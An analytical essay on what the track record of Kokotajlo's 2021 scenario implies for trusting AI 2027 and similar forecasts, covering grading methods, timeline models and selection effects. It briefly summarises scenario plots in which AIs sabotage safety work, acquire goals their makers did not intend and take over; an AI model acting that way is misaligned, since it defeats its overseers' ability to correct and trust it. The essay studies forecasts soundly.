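# What the Record of Earlier AI Scenarios Implies for Trusting Current Ones

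## What an AI scenario is and what it means to trust one

An AI scenario is a dated story of how artificial intelligence and its effects unfold, which its author offers as one plausible course of events. The best-known early example is *What 2026 looks like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, then at a research group called the Center on Long-Term Risk, posted online in August 2021. ChatGPT was still more than a year away. In the story chatbots catch on, companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model, the United States and China fight over computer chips, and in 2026 AI assistants finally start doing useful paid work. Most of that has happened, much of it close to the year Kokotajlo gave. (Not everything did. He also had AI propaganda carving the internet into ideological territories by 2026, and he now thinks he was probably just wrong about that.)

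Kokotajlo has since led a second scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, AI overtakes the best humans at every cognitive task around the end of 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills almost everyone in 2030. The introduction cites the 2021 story as a forecasting success, while conceding that it got many things wrong. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text to make it readable, went further in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He told readers that Kokotajlo had got everything right, then listed exceptions.

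In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), Clara Collier asked Kokotajlo roughly whether a scenario about 2026 that held up well should persuade people to believe current scenarios about 2027 and after. She found parts of *AI 2027* implausible, but the 2021 record made her nervous about thinking so. Kokotajlo's answer on how much the record should change her mind was "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

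### What an author claims by publishing a scenario

Professional forecasters mostly make probability forecasts rather than write stories. A probability forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen by a certain date. In early 2020, Kokotajlo put 40% on human-level machine intelligence by 2040, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, which he now runs. One such forecast is nearly impossible to refute, but a large batch is easy to score, because about 40% of the events a good forecaster rates at 40% should happen.

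A scenario makes many claims, most of them without a stated probability. If twenty independent claims each have a 90% chance of coming true, there is only a 12% chance that all of them will. Kokotajlo accepts this, but he told Collier the exercise is useful because writing out every step exposes plot holes and sometimes shows that a possibility he had dismissed is coherent after all.

In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, supposed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on, so that he would not steer the plot towards an ending he had picked in advance. The *AI 2027* team worked the same way, then scrapped the result and did it again. Kokotajlo made the fairly modest claim that he knew of no other story as detailed as his 2021 one that was clearly more plausible to him. He expected the real world to diverge from it quickly, and he invited anyone who later held the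 divergence against him to produce a better story of their own from 2021.

In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, another of the *AI 2027* authors, explained which parts of that scenario the team meant seriously. On the large points (when AI takes over AI research, whether it ends up with goals its makers did not intend, how far the government steps in), they tried to write what they thought most likely. For smaller details, they had to pick one possibility among many. For example, the AIs in the story need specific goals, and the team gave the version they chose a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

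Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't work either. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. The chance of at least one strange event over two years is then about 52%, but a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include one. The team therefore included some shocks that were each improbable, and Lifland thinks they should probably have included more.

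Other groups write scenarios without picking a single path. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five futures, some with capability plateaus. Policymakers can plan with a set like that, but nobody can judge it right or wrong as they can *AI 2027*.

### Timeline models

People often confuse a scenario with the calculations its authors publish with it, such as a timeline model. To build a timeline model, the modeller picks a milestone, a quantity that grows towards it and a growth rate, then calculates a date or a spread of dates for reaching it.

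The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a simple model to forecast when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model tracks coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds those engineers up, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus 1 then has to climb from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. A reader who thinks the doubling time is 10 months can use that instead and get 42 months.

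The story of *AI 2027* was only loosely tied to its models. Lifland says the forecasts of computing power went more or less straight into the plot. The timeline models came later and mainly explained the authors' reasoning, since moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required extensive rewriting. A mistake in the timeline models is therefore a weaker objection to the story than it looks, and a good timeline model lends little support to the story's details.

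### Modal and median years

The date in the title of *AI 2027* has caused a lot of confusion. The modal year for an event is the most likely year. The median year is the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The two differ when a forecaster thinks an event might come soon but might also take decades. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The modal year is 2027, but the running total is only 30% at the end of that year and doesn't pass 50% until 2029, so the median year is 2029.

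*AI 2027* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At publication in April 2025, its modal year for AGI was 2027, but two co-authors had later medians, 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the drafting began. Alexander, another co-author, suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

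Several newspapers then compared the old modal year with newer medians and so overstated how far the forecast had slipped. Kokotajlo's median did move later, to the end of 2030 by January 2026, but it has since moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The published story does not change when its authors' forecasts do, so a reader in December 2026 has to decide which to trust.

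The distinction also matters for judging Kokotajlo's forecast after 2027. He gave AGI a less than even chance of arriving by the end of that year, so if it doesn't, that will count only mildly against him.

### What the stories assume about AI

Nearly all of these scenarios depend on scaling, which means improving AI models by training them with more computation and data. Scaling is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *AI 2027* gives 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and 2 × 10^25 for its 2023 successor, GPT-4, about 67 times as much. Agent-1, the first important fictional model in the story, takes 4 × 10^27 FLOP, 200 times as much as GPT-4. In 2021, people disagreed about whether scaling would keep producing more capable models.

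The stories also depend on agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act in steps, such as browsing the web, running code and checking the result, until a task is finished. In 2021, Kokotajlo used the word "bureaucracies" for more elaborate arrangements, in which one model calls another and a third reviews the work.

Most people now measure AI agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, times paid specialists on a set of tasks, runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve of the AI's success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses one half. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), when the best models had a time horizon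 of around 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

A time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work unattended, and a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Equal multiples of the horizon are also not equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the data and found the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier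 than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

The tasks are also mostly software work with checkable answers. For their latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested models on work relevant to AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

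That weakness matters because the most dramatic parts of the current scenarios depend on AI research automation, the use of AI to develop better AI. *AI 2027* expresses this as a multiplier. In the text that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better training methods, which *AI 2027* estimates account for about half of overall progress, and excludes gains from buying more computing power. If better AI speeds up research enough, and the research yields still better AI, the result is an intelligence explosion, a rapid run of progress driven by that loop. It is hard to tell whether the loop has started. METR estimated that progress in Anthropic's benchmark scores had sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025 and thought AI probably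 drove much of the gain, but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

### The scenarios whose credibility is at issue

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published the 165-page essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" because training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold a year together. He predicted that hundreds of millions of AI copies would then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

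*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. OpenBrain's coding agents make AI research 50% faster in early 2026, China steals one of its models in early 2027, and an intelligence explosion takes place over the rest of that year. After signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety work, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down, and the story splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

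Also in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the main opposing account in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because firms and institutions adapt slowly however capable the models are. Their account is a worldview more than a dated story. They aim to describe the median outcome but attach no probabilities. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project traces the disagreement to a single premise. The team expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years, which would make arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant.

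*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a newer work from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, looks similar but belongs in a different category. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. It proposes that the US and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. It does contain one forecast, that superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander again recommended the work's authors by pointing to Kokotajlo's accuracy over 2021 to 2025. A good forecasting record is some reason to take the 2030 date seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the plan would work.

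### Details, pace and endings

Someone who says they trust a scenario may mean that they believe its details, its direction and pace, or its ending. Each of these needs its own evidence.

The details are claims such as that a model is stolen in early 2027. Readers can test them by grading each one separately, allowing for how hard it was to foresee. A wrong detail is only limited evidence against a scenario, since the authors thought many of the details unlikely when they wrote them, and a correct one can be luck. Kokotajlo says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years in his 2021 story.

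Direction and pace concern whether the world is passing through the same stages as the story, and how quickly. The evidence for both comes from measuring things like training compute, time horizons and revenue over time. Kokotajlo writes a trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly on track, and then estimates the ratio of real speed to the story's speed. By August 2026 his team put that ratio, the pace multiplier, at about 0.7 to 0.9 for *AI 2027*. But the comparison covers the period up to 2026, which they considered the safest part of the forecast and where they were mostly extending straight lines. In the story, AI speeds up its own development from 2027, and they thought progress from there to AI that outdoes all humans could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they wrote.

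The pace of laboratory progress also leaves the dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor largely open. They say their argument for slow effects holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so a steep time-horizon curve does not refute it, but evidence of fast adoption in consequential work would.

The 2021 record provides no test of how well scenarios predict endings, because Kokotajlo published only as far as 2026, although he meant to keep writing until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." The two endings of *AI 2027* share the events that lead up to the committee's vote, so checking those events cannot show which ending is more likely. The evidence that could favour one over the other concerns whether AI systems acquire goals their makers did not intend, whether anyone would notice in time, and whether companies and governments in a race would agree to slow down.

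## How "What 2026 Looks Like" was graded

Most praise for the 2021 story comes from people who reread it and were impressed. Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) instead scored it claim by claim. His scores are useful, but they depend a good deal on choices that another grader could have made differently.

### What happens in the story

*What 2026 looks like* describes a 2022 in which GPT-3 is obsolete. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models about the size of GPT-3, but trained on images and video as well as text, then fine-tuned (trained further) for conversation. People pay for the chatbots because they are fun, intellectuals find them shallow, and the hype is building. In 2023 the hype is "insane". The biggest models have about half a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They take a year and hundreds of millions of dollars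 to train, and revenue covers that cost within a year or so. Many start-ups build apps, but most of the apps don't work yet. In 2024 nobody trains anything much bigger, the hype fades, the chip shortage eases, and the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. AI has no detectable effect on GDP. The models make dumb mistakes but don't cleverly deceive anyone, and propagandists use them heavily.

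In "What 2026 Looks Like", developers lose interest in model size in 2025 and work on making models run for longer before they answer. One such system plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. Safety researchers set traps to test whether AIs will behave treacherously, but the results are inconclusive because a different setup produces the opposite behaviour. A training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million. In 2026, AI assistants finally do serious paid work, the stock market goes crazy, chips run short again and the internet has split into ideological territories. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, which have learned to describe their own feelings in whatever way their training rewards.

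The published text stops there. In a comment added after ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo wrote that his unfinished draft of 2027 had AI taking over, and that the trends he had used for the earlier years pointed that way. Any grading of the published text therefore covers only the years before the takeover in his draft.

### From sentences to scores

Spicer went through the sections for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and listed everything that could reasonably pass for a meaningful prediction. Some entries are specific, like the one about half a trillion parameters. Others are much looser. For example, he turned "The hype is building" into "In 2022, the hype is building" and then had to decide whether that was true.

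Each claim got two marks, on a scale that the consultancy Arb Research had used for the nonfiction predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Correctness runs from 0 to 2, where 0 is unambiguously wrong, 1 is ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 is unambiguously right. Difficulty runs from 1 to 5:

| Difficulty | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Already generally known |
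| 2 | Expert consensus |
| 3 | Speculative but on trend |
| 4 | Above trend, or oddly detailed |
| 5 | Prescient, with no trend to go on |

Multiplying the two marks gives a score between 0 and 10, which Spicer calls "smartness". Oddly, a wrong claim scores 0 however bold it was, and a near miss on a claim with no trend behind it scores 5, more than the 4 given to a fully correct statement of expert consensus.

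Spicer did the grading in about an hour, or under two minutes a claim, mostly by intuition with a quick search where he felt unsure. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, but it covered hundreds of predictions and most of the time went on finding them. For a better comparison, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) hired an expert forecaster to settle 100 forecasting questions carefully for *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. The forecaster took 13 minutes a question, even with AI help and precise criteria. At that rate, Spicer's list would have taken a full working day.

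Afterwards he showed the scores to Eli Lifland and changed several of the correctness marks. Lifland did not review every claim carefully and does not endorse every score. He also co-authored *AI 2027*, so he was not a very neutral checker.

### The results, and some arithmetic

These are Spicer's marks by year, with the totals and the averages recalculated from his rows:

| Year | Claims | Fully right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Average correctness (0–2) |
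| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1.13 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 | 1.34 |

The bottom row of Spicer's table gives a total of 35, but 19 right, 8 partial and 6 wrong add up to 33, which is also the number of claims he gives elsewhere. A reader pointed out the error in the comments but miscalculated the total as 37.

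The average correctness he reports, 1.43, doesn't match his rows or his printed totals. The rows add up to 47 points over 35 claims, an average of 1.34, and the printed totals give 46 points over 33 claims, an average of 1.39. Reaching 1.43 with 35 claims would take 50 points. Perhaps the average and the table come from different versions of the scores, since he changed some marks after talking to Lifland. The gap is too small to change the overall assessment.

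Dividing the average combined score, 3.37, by the average correctness gives the average difficulty of the claims, weighted by how correct each one was. This is 2.4 using Spicer's average correctness of 1.43 and 2.5 using the recalculated 1.34, so a typical point came from a claim somewhere between expert consensus and "speculative but on trend". Every claim Spicer marked as plainly wrong had a difficulty of 3 or more. Kokotajlo's hits were therefore easier on average than his misses. That would be true of almost any forecaster, but people who cite the record tend not to mention it.

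For Asimov, Arb's figures were 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 combined, and dividing the second by the first gives about 3. Asimov was right much less often, but his graders considered his claims harder. Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair to Asimov, who was predicting 36 years ahead on average. Different people also graded the two sets of predictions.

The share of claims graded fully right falls from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Spicer expected this decline, which is unsurprising in a story where each year builds on an invented one. But there are few claims, and if those about 2022 and 2024 had been equally likely to come true, a gap at least this wide in favour of 2022 would still appear about one time in nine. The mix of claims also changes, because the 2024 section is much longer and many of its paragraphs are about propaganda and censorship.

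Spicer was impressed overall, and surprised that more than half the claims were completely correct when Kokotajlo had offered them as just one way things might go. That reaction is fair, but it doesn't support Alexander's statement in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo got it all right. Spicer graded 16 of the 35 claims as at least partly wrong.

### The largest training run of 2024

One of the three claims Spicer named as most impressive was that revenue in 2023 would cover training costs within a year or so, and the evidence for it is good. As Collier pointed out in Asterisk, OpenAI was earning at a rate of more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, when training a top model cost over $100 million.

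The other two concern the size of models in 2024 and are much harder to grade. In the story, companies spend 2024 playing around with the models they have, and the biggest training run uses "something like 5x10^25 FLOPs", about 170 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Spicer first compared the story's training compute with that of a model he listed as "v3", probably DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That made the story's figure 14 times too high. A reader objected that this was off by more than a factor of ten and suggested xAI's Grok-2, which was trained in 2024 with about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Against Grok-2, the story's figure is 1.7 times too high. Spicer agreed that Grok-2 was the better comparison and updated his spreadsheet.

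The reader was right. The claim is about the biggest run of the year, and "v3" can't have been that, because GPT-4 had already used nearly six times as much compute by 2023. But Grok-2 may not have been the biggest either. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the month Spicer published his grades, so it probably did much of the training in 2024. How much compute it used is uncertain. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that no leading company had yet made a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, but stresses that outsiders know little about training compute. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much as GPT-4, that would be 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the story's figure would be too low by a factor of four.

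Whether the claim was right therefore depends on which model a grader picks and how much error "something like" allows. If it allows a factor of two in either direction, the claim is right for Grok-2 and wrong for the supposed GPT-4.5. If it allows a factor of ten, as the reader's objection implied, the claim is right for both. But a factor of ten either way covers everything from 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26, so a 2021 prediction that the largest run of 2024 would use between 17 and 1,700 times as much compute as GPT-3 would have earned the same mark. That is still a real prediction, because it rules out companies having stopped scaling soon after GPT-3, but it is less startling than the single number.

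Verdicts also conflict on the last of the three claims, that 2024 would bring nothing "substantially bigger". Spicer counted it as one of the best predictions in the story. In Asterisk, Collier listed it among the things that didn't happen, because companies did train some bigger models in 2024, and Kokotajlo answered "Yep." Either verdict can be defended, depending on whether "substantially" means twice as big or ten times. The claim is also nearly the same as the one about compute, since Kokotajlo derived the compute figure from the absence of bigger models. A grader who counts GPT-4.5 as a 2024 model could therefore mark both down for one mistake.

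### Whether the hype faded

Spicer thought the two most wrong claims were that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 and that the chip shortage would ease. In the story, the hype fades because the expectations of 2022 and 2023 don't come true. Chatbots have their fans, but "that userbase is mostly captured already" and growth has slowed. Spicer didn't argue at length against the claim about hype, and one reader replied that the passage seemed completely right.

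The reader has a case if hype means the excitement of people who follow AI closely. In December 2024, the AI newsletter Interconnects (2024) described a year that many observers saw as one of consolidation, in which several companies caught up with GPT-4 and tried to work out what to do with it. Its author thought nothing that year had caused as much excitement as GPT-4's release until OpenAI previewed o3, a much stronger reasoning model, that month. So even by this measure, the lull ended before the end of the year.

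If hype means demand, Spicer's verdict looks right. Kokotajlo now puts the number of chatbot users in the billions, and a userbase that grew to that size by 2026 can't have been mostly captured in 2024.

Spicer listed the passage as one claim, but it contains at least two. If they were scored separately, the claim about fading excitement could get a 1 or even a 2, and the claim about the captured userbase a 0. A combined score of 0 or 1 seems reasonable. If the reader persuaded Spicer to change his 0 to a 2, the number of fully correct claims for 2024 would rise from 7 to 8, and the average for the whole table would rise from 1.34 to 1.40.

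### Kokotajlo's review of 2025 and 2026

Spicer stopped at 2024. In Asterisk Kokotajlo went through the remaining two years with Collier, while 2026 was still under way. They used no scale and kept no list of claims, and Collier chose many of the passages they discussed. Even so, he gave fairly clear verdicts on a number of claims:

| Claim | Year | Kokotajlo's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI agents browse the internet, use a computer and run for long periods | 2025 | Right, though not by training on games like Diplomacy |
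| Researchers set traps for AIs and the results are confusing | 2025 | Right |
| A popular post on the forum LessWrong turns out to be mostly AI-written | 2025 | Doesn't think it happened |
| AI assistants do useful paid work | 2026 | Right |
| Assistants play video games with their users | 2026 | Wrong |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | Too low, already billions |
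| Chatbots move from denying that they have feelings to more interesting answers | 2026 | Partly right, partly wrong |
| The internet splits into ideological territories | 2026 | Probably wrong |

On Spicer's scale, these eight verdicts would average between 0.9 and 1.1, depending on whether a right outcome reached by the wrong route and an estimate that was too low each score 1 or 2. Spicer's average for 2024 was 1.13. Eight claims that came up in a conversation are a poor sample, but they give no reason to think accuracy recovered after 2024.

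Kokotajlo was a fairly strict marker of his own work. On video games, he said he should have done some rough sums, since processing video is very expensive for a model and a ChatGPT that can play Minecraft wouldn't bring OpenAI much extra revenue. He had expected competition for users to push companies away from having chatbots flatly deny that they have feelings, and he now thinks he probably gave market forces too much weight. When Collier brought up a craze from the previous summer in which chatbots and their users developed mystical ideas together, Kokotajlo turned down most of the credit. He had not foreseen that people would post such conversations online, or that the posts would end up in training data and reinforce the behaviour.

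Kokotajlo was less strict about the misses that might show a pattern. Chip factories had come more slowly than in the story, and Collier suggested that people with bullish forecasts tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo replied that factories were only one physical example among many, that the story had no humanoid robots, and that he had been right to leave out self-driving cars. That is a reasonable defence, but a forecaster shouldn't be the only judge of whether his own errors form a pattern.

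Kokotajlo's verdicts also depend on when he gives them. In the comment he wrote after ChatGPT's release, he said that a month earlier he had felt mildly bad about putting chatbots at the centre of the story. ChatGPT's reception persuaded him that things were basically on trend. If he had graded the story just before ChatGPT came out, he would have marked down its focus on chatbots, which is now its most famous success.

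### What the marks leave out

Much of the story is too vague to be clearly right or wrong. Kokotajlo said in Asterisk that his predictions about chip factories were not quantitative enough for anyone to judge how wrong they were. The dates are also hard to grade. The story has the United States and China in a full-on chip battle in 2024. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, listed this as a miss because the US had already restricted chip exports in late 2022. Collier treated it as a success with the wrong year. Read literally, the prediction is correct, because the fight was under way in 2024, even though it began earlier. There is a case for scoring it 0, 1 or 2.

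The grader then has to decide what counts as a claim. One sentence about the biggest models of 2023 gives their number of parameters and their cost, and says that they took a year to train and used a significant fraction of the output of Nvidia and other chipmakers. If three of those four came true, a grader who treats the sentence as one claim would probably give it 1 out of 2, and a grader who splits it would record three hits and a miss. Some claims are easy to overlook. Spicer missed a note in which Kokotajlo predicted that the chatbot market would grow faster than 30% a year, although it contained the word "predict". The 2024 section also mentions "Harris' election" in passing. Kamala Harris ran that year and lost. A strict grader would include the mention, and one interested in AI would skip it.

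A grader's strictness alone can greatly change the hit rate. Peter Diamandis, an admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, reported that 127 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct or essentially correct, a rate of 86%. Dan Luu checked the same list and got 7%.

The same marks can produce different hit rates, depending on the rule for counting a prediction as true. In a separate exercise, 34 volunteers graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false. *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, counts 3 predictions as true if the average mark has to be below 1.5, 6 if the median has to be 1, and 14 if "true" only has to be the most common mark. One prediction, about cochlear implants, was most often marked true but had an average of about 2.5, apparently because the volunteers disagreed about what "widely used" meant. Spicer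 graded alone, so there is no way to tell how much other graders' marks would have differed from his.

Marking difficulty is harder still, because the grader has to reconstruct what a well-informed person thought in August 2021, after living through three and a half years in which chatbots became ordinary. Hindsight can make a correct claim look obvious, or make it look prescient to a grader who doesn't know what insiders were already saying in 2021. For instance, Kokotajlo told Collier that he got his model sizes by extending trends in the work of Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had forecast AI progress from the falling cost of computation. A grader who knows this might give the claim a difficulty of 3, for being on trend, and one who doesn't might give it a 5. If the claim came true, its combined score would be 6 with the first mark and 10 with the second. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned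 the Arb study, writes in *The track record of futurists seems fine* that the difficulty mark for one of its predictions went down to 3 between his first draft and publication, and that he still disagrees.

The marks also can't show whether Kokotajlo was appropriately confident, because he attached no probabilities to his claims. The usual measure of this kind of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, an earlier pilot on Asimov, Spicer had already concluded that the Brier score was the wrong measure for claims like these, and his table of Kokotajlo's claims shows why. Leaving out the partial marks, he judged 19 claims right and 7 wrong. If Kokotajlo had been certain of all 26, his score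 would be 7/26, or 0.27, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. If he had given each a 73% chance, it would be 0.20. His text is the same either way, and although he wasn't claiming certainty, there is no way to recover the probabilities he would have given.

It is hard to know what a good score would be. Karnofsky found no clear benchmark for his science fiction writers, and asked whether getting half your predictions right is any better than writing down things that might happen and flipping a coin. The nearest comparison within AI is probably the State of AI Report, an annual review that makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits and 13 were partial, which is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The same calculation on Spicer's table gives Kokotajlo 54% and 67%, for predictions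 up to three years ahead instead of one.

That is a good result, but it overstates his lead. The State of AI Report chooses predictions that can fail, whereas Spicer's list includes whatever he found in the text, such as the prediction that hype would build. But the State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, which may make its figure too generous. Together, the numbers suggest that Kokotajlo did at least as well as other informed people making deliberate predictions, but they don't show how much better.

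### A language model as the grader

Spicer's larger aim was to find out whether a language model could do this work, so that checking old predictions would take little effort. He and the model had done reasonably well in the Asimov pilot. The model found 15 predictions in an article where Arb's readers found 14. Ten of the readers' predictions matched one of the model's, and the model gave 7 of those 10 the same correctness mark as the readers did.

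Spicer used o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, to find the predictions in Kokotajlo's story. He cut the text into short pieces and asked the model for all the predictions, then showed it the list and asked for more. It returned 29, of which he considered 23 valid. He had counted 33 himself. The model merged separate claims into one and missed others, including the claim that the AIs of 2024 would not cleverly deceive anyone. It also invented dates. From a passage about China and Taiwan in 2024, it produced a prediction for 2030 and graded it as if 2030 had already happened.

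The marking went worse than the extraction. Because o3-mini's knowledge ended in October 2023, Spicer compared marks only for 2022 and 2023. The model's marks differed from his by an average of 0.75 for correctness, on a scale from 0 to 2, and 0.83 for difficulty. On correctness, it did worse than a grader who marked every claim fully right without reading it. Spicer marked 12 claims right, 5 partial and 2 wrong, so that grader would be off by only 0.47 on average. Marking every claim "ambiguous" would give a gap of 0.74. These comparisons are rough because the model's list of claims didn't match Spicer's exactly.

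Spicer blamed part of this on the model's lack of web search, and he hoped to reduce the gap to about 0.2 with a better system. Newer models do this kind of work far more accurately. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro search the web and settle 1,499 forecasting questions, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 breaking ties. A human expert checked 100 of the answers and found 4 wrong.

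But those questions had already been filtered. The system drafted 14,073 questions and kept only those that other AI agents rated "great" for both quality and lack of ambiguity, and "very certainly" possible to settle. About one in nine remained after duplicates were removed. Most of the sentences in Kokotajlo's story would fail this filter. The agents were also weak at noticing when a question has no proper answer, which is the skill most needed for grading vague prose. The expert found three questions in the sample that the system should have thrown out, and it had thrown out one. On their own, the Gemini agents would not have thrown out any question in the set.

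## The earlier scenarios that are rarely quoted

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander presented Kokotajlo as a rare exception among would-be prophets, who nearly always turn out wrong. The more would-be prophets there were, the less surprising that exception is. If dozens of people wrote AI scenarios before 2022, and readers remember and grade only the ones that came out well, this selection effect could make the best scenario look prescient even if its author had no special foresight.

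### The chance of a lucky success

Suppose N people each write a scenario, and each has a chance p of doing as well as Kokotajlo's scenario by luck alone. If their luck is independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 30 writers and a p of 3%, that comes to about 60%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either of them, and the result changes a lot with both:

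| Number of writers (N) | p = 0.5% | p = 3% | p = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 9% | 27% |
| 10 | 5% | 26% | 65% |
| 30 | 14% | 60% | 96% |
| 100 | 39% | 95% | nearly 100% |

Assuming that the writers are independent probably makes these figures too high. Writers who know each other and read the same papers tend to be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, where all 30 write the same story, the chance that it turns out right by luck is only 3%.

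Kokotajlo's score is some evidence of foresight even if there was a 60% chance that someone in the group would do as well by luck. Suppose that one writer in 30 has real foresight, that such a writer scores this well 30% of the time, and that everyone else does so 3% of the time. Among 30 writers, you would expect 0.3 good scores from foresight and 0.87 from luck, so a writer with a good score has about a one in four chance of having foresight. That is much higher than the initial one in 30, but luck is still the more likely explanation. If a third of the writers have foresight, the chance is 83%. How far to trust a good score therefore depends on who was writing scenarios as well as how many writers there were.

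### The workshop

The easiest group to identify is the one Kokotajlo wrote his story for. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) invited people to an online event on 25 and 26 June 2021, which he organised with Katja Grace of AI Impacts, an organisation that researches the future of AI. Participants were to write short scenarios, which AI Impacts calls "vignettes", point out the implausible parts of each other's, and revise. One sample criticism was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Participants didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, and people who didn't want to write could come just to criticise. A smaller trial day had taken place some months earlier.

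The workshop was part of a longer effort described in AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021). Participants write a draft, ask for comments on its realism and revise it until the complaints die down. The project's listed purposes include checking whether abstract views about AI, especially stories of human extinction and supposedly safe outcomes, have a plausible concrete version, but they don't include accurate forecasting. AI Impacts also says it had no systematic method for choosing an unbiased set of scenarios, so even the complete vignettes would not be a fair sample of what people expected in 2021.

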